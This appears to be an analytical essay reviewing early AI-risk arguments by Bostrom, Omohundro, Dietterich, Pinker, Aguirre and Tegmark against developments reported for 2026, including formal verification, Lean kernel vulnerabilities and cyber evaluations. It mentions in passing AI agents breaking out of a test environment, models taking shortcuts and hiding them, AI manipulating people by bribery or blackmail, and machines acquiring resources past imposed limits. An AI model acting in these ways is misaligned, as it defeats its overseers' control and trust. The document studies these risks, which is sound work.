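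3. Once AI reaches human level, it will probably become superintelligent in less time than it took to get to human level from where it stood in 2015.
4. Superintelligence could well be the best or the worst thing ever to happen in human history.

The third claim matters most for his advice, because it means researchers may not have long to study a human-level system before they face something much more capable. He did not argue for this claim in the essay, and he doubted that "human-level" makes much sense for some designs. If progress beyond human level is slow, it becomes more reasonable to study the problem later.

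Bostrom thought that the chance of a good outcome depends mainly on how hard the control problem is, which nobody can change, but that human effort would have "some effect on the odds". He gave no figures, but invented ones can show the form of his argument for funding the field. Suppose there is a 30% chance that things go well whatever anyone does, a 30% chance that they go badly regardless, and a 40% chance that the outcome depends on preparation. If research raises the chance of success in that last case from 50% to 60%, the overall chance of a good outcome rises from 50% to 54%.

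He argued for starting early, both to make progress on questions such as how to transfer human values to software and to recruit very able people who would already be in place when the nature of the challenge became clearer. He thought the field most needed mathematicians, theoretical computer scientists and maybe philosophers. The recruitment argument is the stronger one, since it could hold even if the early research led nowhere. Someone who has spent five years on the wrong model of the problem will probably still recognize a better one sooner than a newcomer would, unless they have become too attached to the old one.

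In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) described what such recruits might do. Their research agenda for MIRI asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals people give it, how to specify good goals formally, and how to get an agent to help its programmers correct it. They used the history of chess to explain their approach. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play the game, because a chess move, unlike a step in algebra, does not follow necessarily from what came before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which searches the whole tree of moves and replies. No computer could do this, but programmers now knew what their shortcuts should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description for an agent that people could trust.

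Developers built today's language models without such a theory. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that applications often come before theory, but thought this order too dangerous where mistakes could kill people. Bostrom's list of useful talents also omits experimenters, although much of the safety research of 2026 consists of experiments on trained models, as at Anthropic and Google.

### Whether the universe could find a 500-bit key

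Omohundro rejected the fear that intelligent systems will become impossible to control. He argued that such systems must obey the laws of physics and mathematics, and gave the example of a cryptographic key, a secret string of zeros and ones that unlocks encrypted data. Citing the physicist Seth Lloyd's analysis of the computing power of the universe, he wrote that even the entire universe, acting as a giant quantum computer, could not have discovered a "500 bit hard" key in the time since the big bang.

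There are 2⁵⁰⁰ possible keys of that length, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd used a theorem of quantum mechanics that limits how many elementary operations a system can perform per second, given its energy. He calculated that all the matter in the observable universe could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations in its entire history. An ordinary computer that tries keys one at a time has to test half of them on average. Even if each test took a single operation, the universe would have fallen short by a factor of about 10³⁰.

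But Omohundro specified a quantum computer, which needs far fewer tests. Grover's algorithm finds one item among N in about (π/4)√N steps, and Zalka (2008), in *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal*, proved that no quantum method can do better if it can only test candidates. For a 500-bit key, that is (π/4) × 2²⁵⁰, or about 1.4 × 10⁷⁵ steps. If only the number of operations mattered, the universe could have found the key with a factor of about 10⁴⁵ to spare.

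Time makes the search harder, because a quantum computer has to take these steps one after another. The universe is about 10⁶⁰ Planck times old, and Lloyd's 10¹²⁰ is the square of that age. A Planck time is about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. If no step can be shorter than that, a single machine has had time for only about 10⁶⁰ steps. Zalka showed that S quantum computers working together finish only √S times sooner, so making up the missing factor of 10¹⁵ would require dividing the universe into about 10³⁰ machines. Together they would perform about 10⁹⁰ operations, still far fewer than Lloyd's 10¹²⁰.

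| Way of finding a 500-bit key | Tests in total | Consecutive tests per machine | Within Lloyd's limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computers | about 10¹⁵⁰ | depends on the number of machines | No, too many operations |
| One quantum computer | about 10⁷⁵ | about 10⁷⁵ | No, too little time |
| 10³⁰ quantum computers | about 10⁹⁰ | about 10⁶⁰ | Yes |

So Omohundro's claim, which appealed to the limits of physics, does not hold as stated. It is almost certainly true of any machine people could build, but because of engineering limits. Testing a real key takes many operations, and no known device performs even one in a Planck time.

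The example works with a longer key. A quantum search for a 1,000-bit key needs more than 10¹⁵⁰ steps, which exceeds Lloyd's limit however many machines share the work. The defender only has to store 500 more bits. Omohundro was therefore right about the general principle that a defender can stay ahead of an attacker who has to guess, using few extra resources.

The word "hard" in his example also matters, because Zalka's proof covers only an attacker who tests keys without learning anything from how the cipher works. In 1999 researchers with ordinary computers broke a 512-bit key for RSA, a widely used cipher. They could do this because RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring a large number, and there are much quicker ways to do that than trying every possibility.

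### Proofs, specifications and people

Omohundro knew that an attacker seldom needs to guess a key, because it may be easier to exploit a bug in the program that uses the key or to deceive the person who holds it. He thought recent hacks had shown existing computer systems to be "woefully inadequate", and he called for software that engineers could prove correct and secure. He hoped to build it partly from blockchain smart contracts, which are programs that many computers run together so that no single party can alter the result.

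Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, developed this into a much larger plan. Computer chips would not run any program without a proof that it meets a specification. DNA synthesis machines and drones would not operate without a proof of safety. The plan relies on proofs being easy to check even when they are extremely hard to find. Tegmark and Omohundro mentioned a proof checker with only 300 lines of code. People could therefore let an AI they did not trust write the proofs, because a sound checker rejects a bad proof whatever its author's motives. This gets around a problem that Soares and Fallenstein had raised, that nobody can safely delegate safety research to a machine with reasons to deceive its programmers.

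In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro admitted that no AI could yet write such proofs well enough, but they correctly expected that one soon would. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and, in the process, found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, or nearly 1.5 million per library (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). Google's agents wrote over three million lines to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal (Kohli and Chaudhuri, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, 2026). In mathematics, about 45% of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October came with code for the proof checker Lean (Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*,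 2026).

Nobody could read that much proof, so a lot depends on the checker. In December 2025, Kleppmann (2025) forecast in *Prediction* that AI would make software verification mainstream, and within a year it had. He also thought it would be "virtually impossible" to sneak an invalid proof past the checker, which was a little overconfident, at least for Lean. Its creator, de Moura (2026), wrote in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, and cited two reports on such problems from August 2026 alone.

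Lean now comes with four additional kernels. Claude wrote one of them under heavy human supervision and proved it consistent, which rules out programming mistakes in the kernel itself. The compiler that turns it into a working program could still have bugs, so the developers made another version in a different programming language. If each version had a one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting a particular false proof, and their faults were unrelated, the chance that both would accept it would be one in a million, but if they shared the fault, the chance would still be one in a thousand.

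Even a perfect checker confirms only that a program meets its specification. Suppose engineers prove that an electronic lock opens only when somebody enters the right code. The proof rules out every bug that would open the lock without the code, but it doesn't stop a burglar from watching the owner type it or taking the door off its hinges. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) wrote in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficulty has moved to writing specifications and choosing the right assumptions. Keles (2026) was very optimistic about formal verification in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, but pointed out that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

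Tegmark and Omohundro wanted people to keep writing the specifications, with help from AI. They started with modest ones, such as that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials, and left the complex requirement "don't drive humanity extinct" for later. The same requirement is a problem for Bostrom and Russell, because a specification that rules out everything people would regret must contain most of what people value.

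They also expected AI to be able to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail. They proposed taking dangerous decisions away from small groups and having secure hardware make them under precise conditions, with further provable rules for changing those conditions. This would leave fewer people worth bribing. But people would still have to write the conditions and vote on changes, and a proof that a machine counts the votes correctly can't guarantee that nobody has deceived the voters.

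Tegmark and Omohundro argued that their plan was nevertheless probably the only one that could prevent a catastrophe. They relied on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of a theory has a proof. They reasoned that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may well find it. But a "model" here is any situation consistent with the engineers' assumptions, and a violation in one of those may be impossible in the real world. The opposite error, in which a property has a valid proof but fails because the real world does not fit the assumptions, is more dangerous. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), worried that a proof might become irrelevant the next time physicists revise their theories. An overheated chip that turns a 0 into a 1 could also make a proven property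 fail.

The proofs for Signal and the 123 libraries are also about ordinary software that an AI might attack, not about the AI itself. Tegmark and Omohundro thought the inner workings of language models were too messy to verify. They hoped researchers would learn to extract the knowledge stored in these models and rewrite it as ordinary programs. That is a far bigger task than proving things about programs people have already written.

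Attackers have improved too. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

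This result supports what Omohundro wrote about the weakness of existing systems. It does not refute his claim that better ones could withstand attack, because nobody had proved that this network was secure. Better systems may take a long time to arrive, since an intruder needs only one way in and a company's network contains far more than a few verified libraries.

### Dietterich's fourth step

Dietterich objected to comparing AI to a nuclear chain reaction. He wrote that the comparison suggests researchers are handling a kind of "Smartonium" that will explode if they pile up enough of it in one place. He argued that an intelligence explosion would instead require somebody to build a system that repeats four steps.

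The system must first be able to do experiments, because pure reasoning seldom adds much to human knowledge outside mathematics and parts of physics. From these experiments it must then discover what Dietterich called simplifying structures, regularities that make an otherwise hopeless calculation manageable. Suppose a driver wants to choose the set of parcels that best fills a van. With 50 parcels there are 2⁵⁰ possible sets, or about a million billion, and each further parcel doubles the number. If a computer has to check every set, doubling its speed lets it handle only one more parcel in the same time. Greater speed alone would not produce an intelligence explosion, because the system would have to keep finding new shortcuts.

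Norvig made a similar point in a passage that MIRI excerpted, writing that some problems need more computing power than any amount of cleverness can supply. Both were right about perfect answers to the hardest cases. But a van that is 99% full is usually good enough for its driver, and a machine does not need perfect solutions to become much better than people at designing machines.

In the third step, the system uses its discoveries to design and build new computers and algorithms. In the fourth, it gives these creations the autonomy and resources to go through all the steps themselves. Dietterich knew of no system that had done this. He thought the first three steps were feasible, would bring great benefits, and would not by themselves risk a chain reaction. Lean's new kernel is a good example of the third step without the fourth. Claude implemented a program that checks Lean's main library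 with 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel, but the program only checks proofs and does not design anything.

Dietterich considered stopping the process earlier. Researchers might run out of shortcuts to discover, but he thought few would say they had. Governments might regulate the automated design of computers and algorithms, but he noted that similar rules for synthetic biology had been proposed but never adopted, and would be hard to enforce. He therefore wanted to limit the resources that an automated designer can give to what it designs.

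Suppose that one new design in 1,000 succeeds, and that each successful machine may build and test 500 designs. Each machine then leaves half a successful successor on average, so the line dies out. But this limit works only if enough designs fail. If the machines improve until one design in 100 succeeds, the same limit gives each machine five successors on average, and after six generations there are more than 15,000. To keep control, engineers would have to tighten the limit as the machines became better designers, which is when raising it would be most profitable.

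Competition makes this harder. Suppose a company that lifts the limit gains 2 and its rival loses 3. Each company then does better by lifting it, whatever the other does, but if both lift it, each ends up 1 worse off than if neither had. Now suppose each company that lifts the limit also creates a 1% risk of a disaster in which both would lose 100. This reduces the company's expected gain from 2 to 1, so it still lifts the limit. It would hold back only if it thought the risk was above 2%, and it has no commercial reason to count the harm to everyone else.

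Omohundro described this pressure in the same collection. He listed autonomous missiles, high-frequency trading and cyber defence among the arms races of 2014, and expected them to lead to faster deployment than would otherwise be desirable. Armed forces also cannot easily check whether a rival is keeping to a limit that exists only as settings inside its computers. Dietterich had rejected rules for automated design partly because they would be hard to enforce. His own limit applies to the same laboratories and often to the same machines, so it would be hard to enforce too.

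Some limits have survived commercial competition so far. In September 2026 OpenAI described an evaluation that can block a model before the company's own staff use it, and said it monitors everything its agents do, including their written reasoning. This resembles what Dietterich wanted, although the company sets its own standard.

Dietterich also assumed that engineers can enforce a limit once they have set it. He mentioned that a devious system might persuade people to give it more resources, but dismissed this as good material for science fiction. A system might also take resources without asking. The OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 did not need to persuade anyone, and the models that the AI Security Institute tested could probably get past many of the barriers that companies now rely on. Enforcing Dietterich's limit would therefore require something like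 Omohundro's secure computers.

His final rule, which would be hard to follow literally, was that people must not give autonomy to systems they do not understand and cannot control. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, whose reply MIRI also excerpted, thought that people might never understand step by step what their automated systems do, and might have to learn from experience when to trust them. Companies that now let a language model run commands on their computers have accepted some version of this view.

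### Table saws and seat belts

Pinker thought that fears of computers running amok were "a waste of emotional energy". He found it bizarre to suppose that roboticists would not build in safeguards as they went along, which would take only the common sense that went into food processors, table saws, space heaters and cars. In his view, the fear that a machine would be so clever at pursuing one goal that it violated its others assumes that AI will arrive faster than engineers can design fail-safe precautions. He described progress as "hype-defyingly slow" and expected plenty of time for feedback, "with humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage".

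He also doubted that anyone would ever have a sustained economic motive to build a machine that matches and exceeds the human mind, though Google was already paying Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman to try to build one.

Pinker's estimate of the pace has not held up well, at least for hacking. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December two other models were succeeding every time against a much better protected network. Eight months is a short time to learn from feedback and redesign a safeguard.

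Cars are an awkward example for his argument in any case. The United States did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968, sixty years after Ford introduced the Model T. Engineers had time and presumably common sense, but manufacturers sold cars without belts for decades while people died in crashes. Feedback did eventually make cars safer, because each crash killed only a few people and everyone else could learn from it.

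Pinker also wrote that the danger was closer to the Y2K bug than to the Manhattan Project. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so 2000 would look like 1900. People still disagree about how much of the spending on repairs was necessary, but programmers looked for the faults and corrected them years ahead because they knew that waiting for feedback on 1 January 2000 would be too late. Advocates of early work on AI safety could have used the same example.

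Russell offered a better comparison, quoted in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. Nuclear fusion researchers treat containing the reaction as one of the main problems of their field, and he expected AI researchers to come to see control the same way. The comparison supports much of Pinker's position, since the engineers who build the machine would also make it safe. But containing a fusion reaction has taken decades of research and requires more than common sense.

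A guard on a table saw works because the saw does the same thing in a workshop as it did in the test. Soares and Fallenstein argued that a very capable AI would be different because it could find strategies its designers had never imagined. Even extensive testing would not show that a safeguard would hold, so they thought designers also needed to understand why a system should behave well outside the test.

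Pinker also considered deliberate misuse. He argued that an evil genius who wanted to release an army of destructive robots would need a thirst for pointless mass murder and great technical skill, a team of loyal and competent conspirators, perfect secrecy, and luck in avoiding detection and blunders. Each condition makes the plot less likely. If each of the four has a one-in-ten chance of being met, the chance of meeting them all is one in 10,000.

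That was a sensible way to think about conspiracies in 2015. But if an AI can do the team's work, the plotter no longer has to recruit people or trust them to keep quiet. Removing these conditions raises the chance to one in 100, even if nobody becomes more murderous. The AI Security Institute's result suggests that this has begun to happen for computer attacks, since the models needed no human help. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards. The safeguards on the public versions may stop most people who try to misuse them, but they won't stop anyone who can obtain a comparable model without safeguards.

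## The physicists' argument from small probabilities and large stakes

Pinker thought an evil genius with an army of robots would need too much luck to be worth worrying about. The physicists who worried about AI mostly asked how unlikely a catastrophe has to be before people can ignore it. They set that threshold very low for human extinction, lower than any probability someone could honestly claim for AI. This puts the burden of proof on those who say there is no danger.

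The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of CSER, later gave this rule a slogan. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) wrote that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. He compared the rule to a criminal trial, where the prosecution carries the burden of proof because a false conviction does so much harm.

### Aguirre's odds

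Aguirre started from the one known case of intelligence that can build technology. Evolution produced it over millions of generations of creatures interacting with a very rich environment. He suspected that an artificial version would take nearly as much computation, which would put it out of reach for many decades. But he did not set the probability at zero. He multiplied the chance that this analysis was wrong by the probability that AI experts tended to give:

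P(general AI) = P(his analysis is wrong) × P(general AI, according to experts)

He published only the results, 1% within ten years and 10% within thirty. If he saw a 20% chance that he was wrong, the experts' figures would have to be 5% and 50%. The experts' thirty-year figure cannot exceed 100%, so he must have given himself at least a 10% chance of being wrong. He called their numbers only "somewhat higher" than his, which suggests he put that chance well above 10%.

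He expected researchers to build the first general AI by cobbling together separate systems for vision, language and planning, many of them opaque, that would just barely work together. Human minds are roughly stable because evolution has tested them, but he thought this AI would probably be "insane", and that a superintelligence that grew out of it could be badly flawed but still very effective. He didn't estimate the chance that general AI would lead to disaster. If it were 50%, the risk over thirty years would be 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%.

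Aguirre's ten years ran out in January 2025 without a system that most people would have called general AI. But his reasons for expecting a long wait have held up badly. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, cites measurements showing that the length of the tasks language models can complete has grown exponentially. By December 2026 models had written hundreds of papers of new mathematics and could break into a well-protected simulated company network without help. Today's agents arguably meet Aguirre's definition of general AI, and the main doubt is how much they learn from experience after training. Either way, his estimate of 10% by 2045 now looks far too low. This weakens his argument less than his forecast, because he had allowed for being wrong and an earlier arrival makes preparation more urgent.

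He correctly predicted that the systems would be opaque and based on deep learning, but not how they would be built. He expected them to be cobbled together, whereas developers train a single large network on text, and the result is usually coherent. Its worst known faults, such as taking shortcuts and hiding them, look more like the problem Russell described than like insanity.

### What physicists did about colliders

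Aguirre was frustrated by people who say that they expect X and so are not worried about Y. He thought this was fine for small matters, but that even 99% confidence in X is not enough when the future of humanity is at stake. He wrote that nobody would have built the Large Hadron Collider if there had been a 1% chance of its making black holes that consumed the world. Physicists had "extremely compelling arguments" that it would not. He wanted researchers to find equally compelling reasons not to worry about AI or, failing that, to create some.

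Four of the nine risk-concerned contributors had worked on collider risks. In 1983, Rees and Piet Hut studied whether a collider could make empty space collapse into a different state, which would destroy everything as it spread. In 1999, Wilczek replied to a published letter about black holes at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory. He dismissed the black holes but mentioned strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might turn all the matter around them into more strangelets. He called such a disaster "not plausible". According to Eric Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009), questions about the collider's safety spread through the media anyway, and the laboratory's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a report.

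Their report relied partly on cosmic rays, fast particles from space that collide naturally. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, cited Hut and Rees's estimate that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had already happened where their effects would have reached us. The collider would add about 2 × 10¹¹. Since none of the natural collisions had made space collapse, they put the chance that the collider would do so below 2 × 10¹¹ / 10⁴⁷, or 2 × 10⁻³⁶. For strangelets, they noted that the Moon had survived about 10²⁸ collisions.

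Jaffe and colleagues declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable, or to weigh the probability of a disaster against its severity. They relied instead on "compelling physics arguments". Their conclusion fits Aguirre's account, but they did not reach it by the kind of weighing he recommended. The physicist Adrian Kent complained in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that few people had grappled with how to make such arguments reassuring enough.

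Some of the arguments were also weaker than they looked. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), advances in string theory later undermined Wilczek's reasons for thinking that colliders could not make black holes. In 2005 Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the argument from cosmic rays. Nobody survives to observe the destruction of their own planet, so even if planets were often destroyed, the few survivors would see an intact Earth and Moon, just as we do. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, but by then the collider had been running for five years.

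### When the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, generalized from such mistakes. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives the probability only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the soundness of the argument, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

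Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The chance of a catastrophe that the argument missed is then one in a million, a thousand times larger than the report's own figure. Aguirre's forecast has the same form. His analysis implied almost no chance of general AI soon, so nearly all of his 1% estimate came from the possibility that the analysis was wrong.

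One in a thousand is a fair estimate for the share of arguments that are flawed. Ord and colleagues cited research suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the top ones. An influential paper on strangelets needed about 30 steps to show that the risk was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned far smaller probabilities, below 10⁻⁴⁰, in a talk about black holes at the LHC. No human argument is reliable enough to support a probability that small by itself.

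P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails, is the hard part to estimate. An engineer who finds a mistake in the calculations for a bridge should check them again, but the bridge will probably stand. Ord and colleagues admitted that nobody has much idea what this chance is for a collider, but they showed how low it would have to be. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume the chance was that low without a further argument.

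Independent arguments make a safety case much stronger. A later study of the LHC by Mangano and a colleague gave three arguments that tiny black holes would not destroy the Earth. First, several theories predict that they evaporate at once. Second, if they did not evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would then have left some inside the Earth long ago. Third, any that could destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a one-in-100 chance of being wrong, and their faults were unrelated, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a million.

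Superintelligence has no comparable natural record, and researchers have no established theory from which to calculate what one would do. Aguirre was therefore right that the worriers' opponents cannot meet the standard physicists set for colliders. But he was inconsistent about what follows from failing it. A collider that failed would have stayed switched off, yet he wrote that people neither could nor should try to stop AI in general. His argument, as he used it, supports safety research but is little help in deciding when to stop building.

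### LA-602 and the first nuclear test

Tallinn thought the Manhattan Project scientists had set a good example. He said their report LA-602, on whether a nuclear explosion could burn up the atmosphere, was probably the first research on existential risk. He dated it to six months before the first nuclear test, but that date appears to be wrong. The test took place on 16 July 1945, and Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* describes a 1946 report that summarized the calculations. Häggström also cites the report as a 1946 work, but writes as if the scientists had finished it before the test.

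The calculations were older than Tallinn implied. Ord (2022), in a history of the bomb's development, traces them to the summer of 1942, when Edward Teller realized that a bomb would produce heat without precedent on Earth. The heat might start a fusion reaction in the air or the oceans that would spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run that risk. The group immediately did further calculations, which convinced Teller and the others that it could not happen.

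So Tallinn was right that the scientists studied the risk before the test, but their work was more hurried and private than his essay suggests. Ord notes that wartime secrecy ruled out external review and that the scientists had strong reasons to want a reassuring answer. He would have liked a second team to check the problem independently and a third to make the best case against going ahead. He also doubts that their calculations were reliable enough. In 1954, when Los Alamos scientists knew more and had spent longer on the calculation, they expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 5 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would not contribute.

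LA-602 is still a good example of careful method. Wherever the three scientists were uncertain, they assumed the more dangerous value, and they still found that the hot air would lose energy by radiation faster than fusion could supply it. Even so, they called further work "highly desirable". Häggström compares this with OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which said that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and that further research was needed, though OpenAI released the model anyway. The physicists could calculate what the air would do, while OpenAI had to infer what GPT-4 might do from a limited set of tests.

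Tegmark has tried to supply the missing calculation. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Tegmark and colleagues, proposes the name "Compton constant" for the probability that people lose control of a superintelligence. The name comes from a story, which the paper calls apocryphal, that Compton approved the test after the chance of igniting the atmosphere was estimated at less than three in 100,000. According to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), Tegmark had calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. But the paper cautions that its method would give a realistic estimate only after evaluation in more realistic settings. Ord and colleagues' formula applies here too, but doubts about the argument for such a high probability should usually lower the estimate rather than raise it.

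### A day's notice

Russell used nuclear physics for a different purpose in his 2014 comment on Lanier's talk. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had suggested that intelligent machines might be centuries away. Russell answered that only hours can pass between an expert declaring something impossible and someone having the idea that makes it possible. His example was Rutherford, a world authority on radioactivity, who said on 11 September 1933 that anyone hoping to get power from the transmutation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilárd thought of a chain reaction driven by neutrons.

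Szilárd had only an idea. Ord describes how Szilárd looked for a suitable material for years without success, since nobody yet knew about nuclear fission, and the first bomb came twelve years after his walk. Rutherford is also remembered here because he was wrong, while experts who call perpetual motion machines impossible have been right every time. Russell added that none of this proved AI would be the end of the world. The story does show that an expert's confidence is poor evidence when the stakes are high, because a single new idea may prove the expert wrong.

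### Would tiny probabilities justify anything?

The usual objection to this kind of reasoning is that it also justifies absurd conclusions. If a large enough harm always outweighs its low probability, a stranger can demand your wallet by threatening to kill a quadrillion people with magic. You are almost certain he is lying, but he can always add victims until the reasoning tells you to hand it over. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

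Practical people make a similar complaint. The day before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make its seals fail, and a NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. The shuttle exploded, killing all seven crew members. Price uses the case to show how badly people can judge whether a risk is tiny. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of one in 100,000, while engineers put the risk at about one in 100.

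Ord and colleagues replied that the argument does not apply to harmless acts, such as dropping a pencil. Nobody can rule out that dropping it will destroy the world, but nobody knows of a way it could, and not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two possibilities cancel out. They do not obviously cancel out for a machine that is more capable than people and has the wrong goal, since Russell and Omohundro described specific ways it could do harm.

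Price replied that the objection is irrelevant to AI because the probabilities that researchers give are far from tiny. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports odds of 10%, 20% and sometimes far more. These are opinions, with no measured frequency to compare them with, but even a tenth of the lowest figure is 1%, which is far more than one chance in a quadrillion.

The argument also does not depend on enormous stakes. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive comes to 8,000 expected deaths. Using Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ possible future people instead of today's population raises the figure to 10 billion. Häggström does not want to rest his case on numbers like the second, which he thinks come too close to Pascal. He asks why anyone would argue about people a million years from now when the danger is to everyone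 alive today.

The objection has more force against drastic measures. If the risk is 1% and research could remove a hundredth of it, that research would save 800,000 lives on average, so it would be worth paying for even if the estimate were ten times too high. Halting AI is harder to justify because it would also mean giving up cures and other benefits, perhaps including protection from other catastrophes. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström cites, would accept up to a 2% risk of extinction for this reason. Häggström points out that such a limit cannot apply separately to every new model. At 2% each, 35 releases would make extinction more likely than not.

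### Wilczek's paranoid soldiers

Like Bostrom, Wilczek relied on Hume's view that reason is "the slave of the passions". He applied it to machines, arguing that incentives, not abstract logic, drive behaviour. He therefore concluded that the most dangerous incentives people were likely to give powerful AI would come from the armed forces, which have vast resources, invest heavily in AI and feel compelled to compete.

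A vigilant defence system can become paranoid. If it scores a missed attack at −1,000 and a strike on something harmless at −1, it does best to fire whenever the chance of an attack is above about 0.1%. If its designers make it more alert by reducing the penalty for a mistaken strike to −0.1, that threshold falls to about 0.01%. If the other side has a similar machine, each will detect the other preparing to shoot and raise its own estimate of the chance of an attack.

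Like the physicists, this machine treats missing a real threat as far worse than a false alarm, so it responds even to very small probabilities. That rule is sensible when the response is to look more closely, but this machine opens fire, which may be as bad as the threat itself. Anyone who reasons like Aguirre therefore has good reason to ask what harm their own precautions might cause.

Wilczek's scenario is one of the more plausible in the collection because it requires no superintelligence or exotic goal, but it is less clear that the scenario would end in extinction. Krauss (2015), in *What, Me Worry?*, also singled out military command for caution, but he concluded that with enough redundancy and safeguards, machines would not necessarily make worse decisions than people. He cited the Cuban missile crisis as an example of how much decisions in war depend on intuition and personal communication,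 and thought machines might acquire both.

### Tegmark's eight misconceptions

Tegmark complained that ill-informed views were nearly drowning out the calls for sober research, and he listed the eight loudest. He answered some with arguments and others with something closer to jokes. Häggström (2015) reproduced the list with approval in *What I think about What to Think About Machines That Think*.

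| View on the list | Tegmark's reply | Does he answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scaremongering in the press | Fear sells, so read our open letter instead | He dismisses it, fairly, as it is no argument against research |
| "It's impossible" | The brain is a computer made of quarks, and no law of physics forbids a better one | Yes |
| "It won't happen in our lifetime" | Most AI researchers at a recent conference put the odds above 50% | Partly |
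| "Machines can't control humans" | People control tigers by being smarter, not stronger | Partly |
| "Machines don't have goals" | Many AI systems have programmed goals | Partly |
| "AI isn't intrinsically malevolent" | True, but people who build a dam do not hate the ants in its way | Yes |
| "Humans deserve to be replaced" | Ask any parent | He dismisses it |
| "AI worriers don't understand how computers work" | The AI researchers at the conference laughed | He dismisses it |

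Tegmark's own institute had organised the conference, so the people there were probably more interested in advanced AI than most of their colleagues. The poll still served his purpose of showing that nobody should dismiss the possibility as science fiction. His reply about goals is true but brief. A chess program has a goal, but as its defenders have pointed out, that goal means nothing away from the board.

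The tiger example illustrates that intelligence can beat strength, but it leaves out the advantages that developers have, since tigers did not design people and could not test or retrain them before releasing them. The ant example is better because it shows how a machine could do great harm without any ill will. But a dam that destroys one anthill leaves plenty of other ants, so to argue for extinction Tegmark needs something like Omohundro's claim that a machine would go on acquiring resources.

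The parent's objection to a replacement child is serious because it raises the question of who gets a say, though Tegmark offers it as a quip. The list of eight misconceptions omits the most sensible opposing view, Pinker's, that engineers will notice problems as they arise and fix them. Someone could reject all eight misconceptions and still agree with Pinker.

### Rees and the physicists who were not worried

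Rees believed that people disagreed about the speed of AI's progress rather than its direction. The cautious expected machines to take centuries rather than decades to overtake most human abilities, but he thought even centuries were an instant compared with the billions of years ahead. Brains made of cells are limited in size and processing power, and humans may already be close to those limits. Computers do not have those limits and do not need a biosphere. He expected machines to do most of their building and thinking in space, and thought older civilizations elsewhere had probably already made the same transition.

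This view makes the stakes harder to calculate. If machines will understand the universe far better than people can, losing humanity might be a tragedy or more like the end of a childhood, depending on how it happens and what the machines are like. Rees mentioned both a hostile takeover and a peaceful merger of people with computers, but did not say which he expected. Other physicists in the collection show that he was also wrong that the disagreement was basically about speed.

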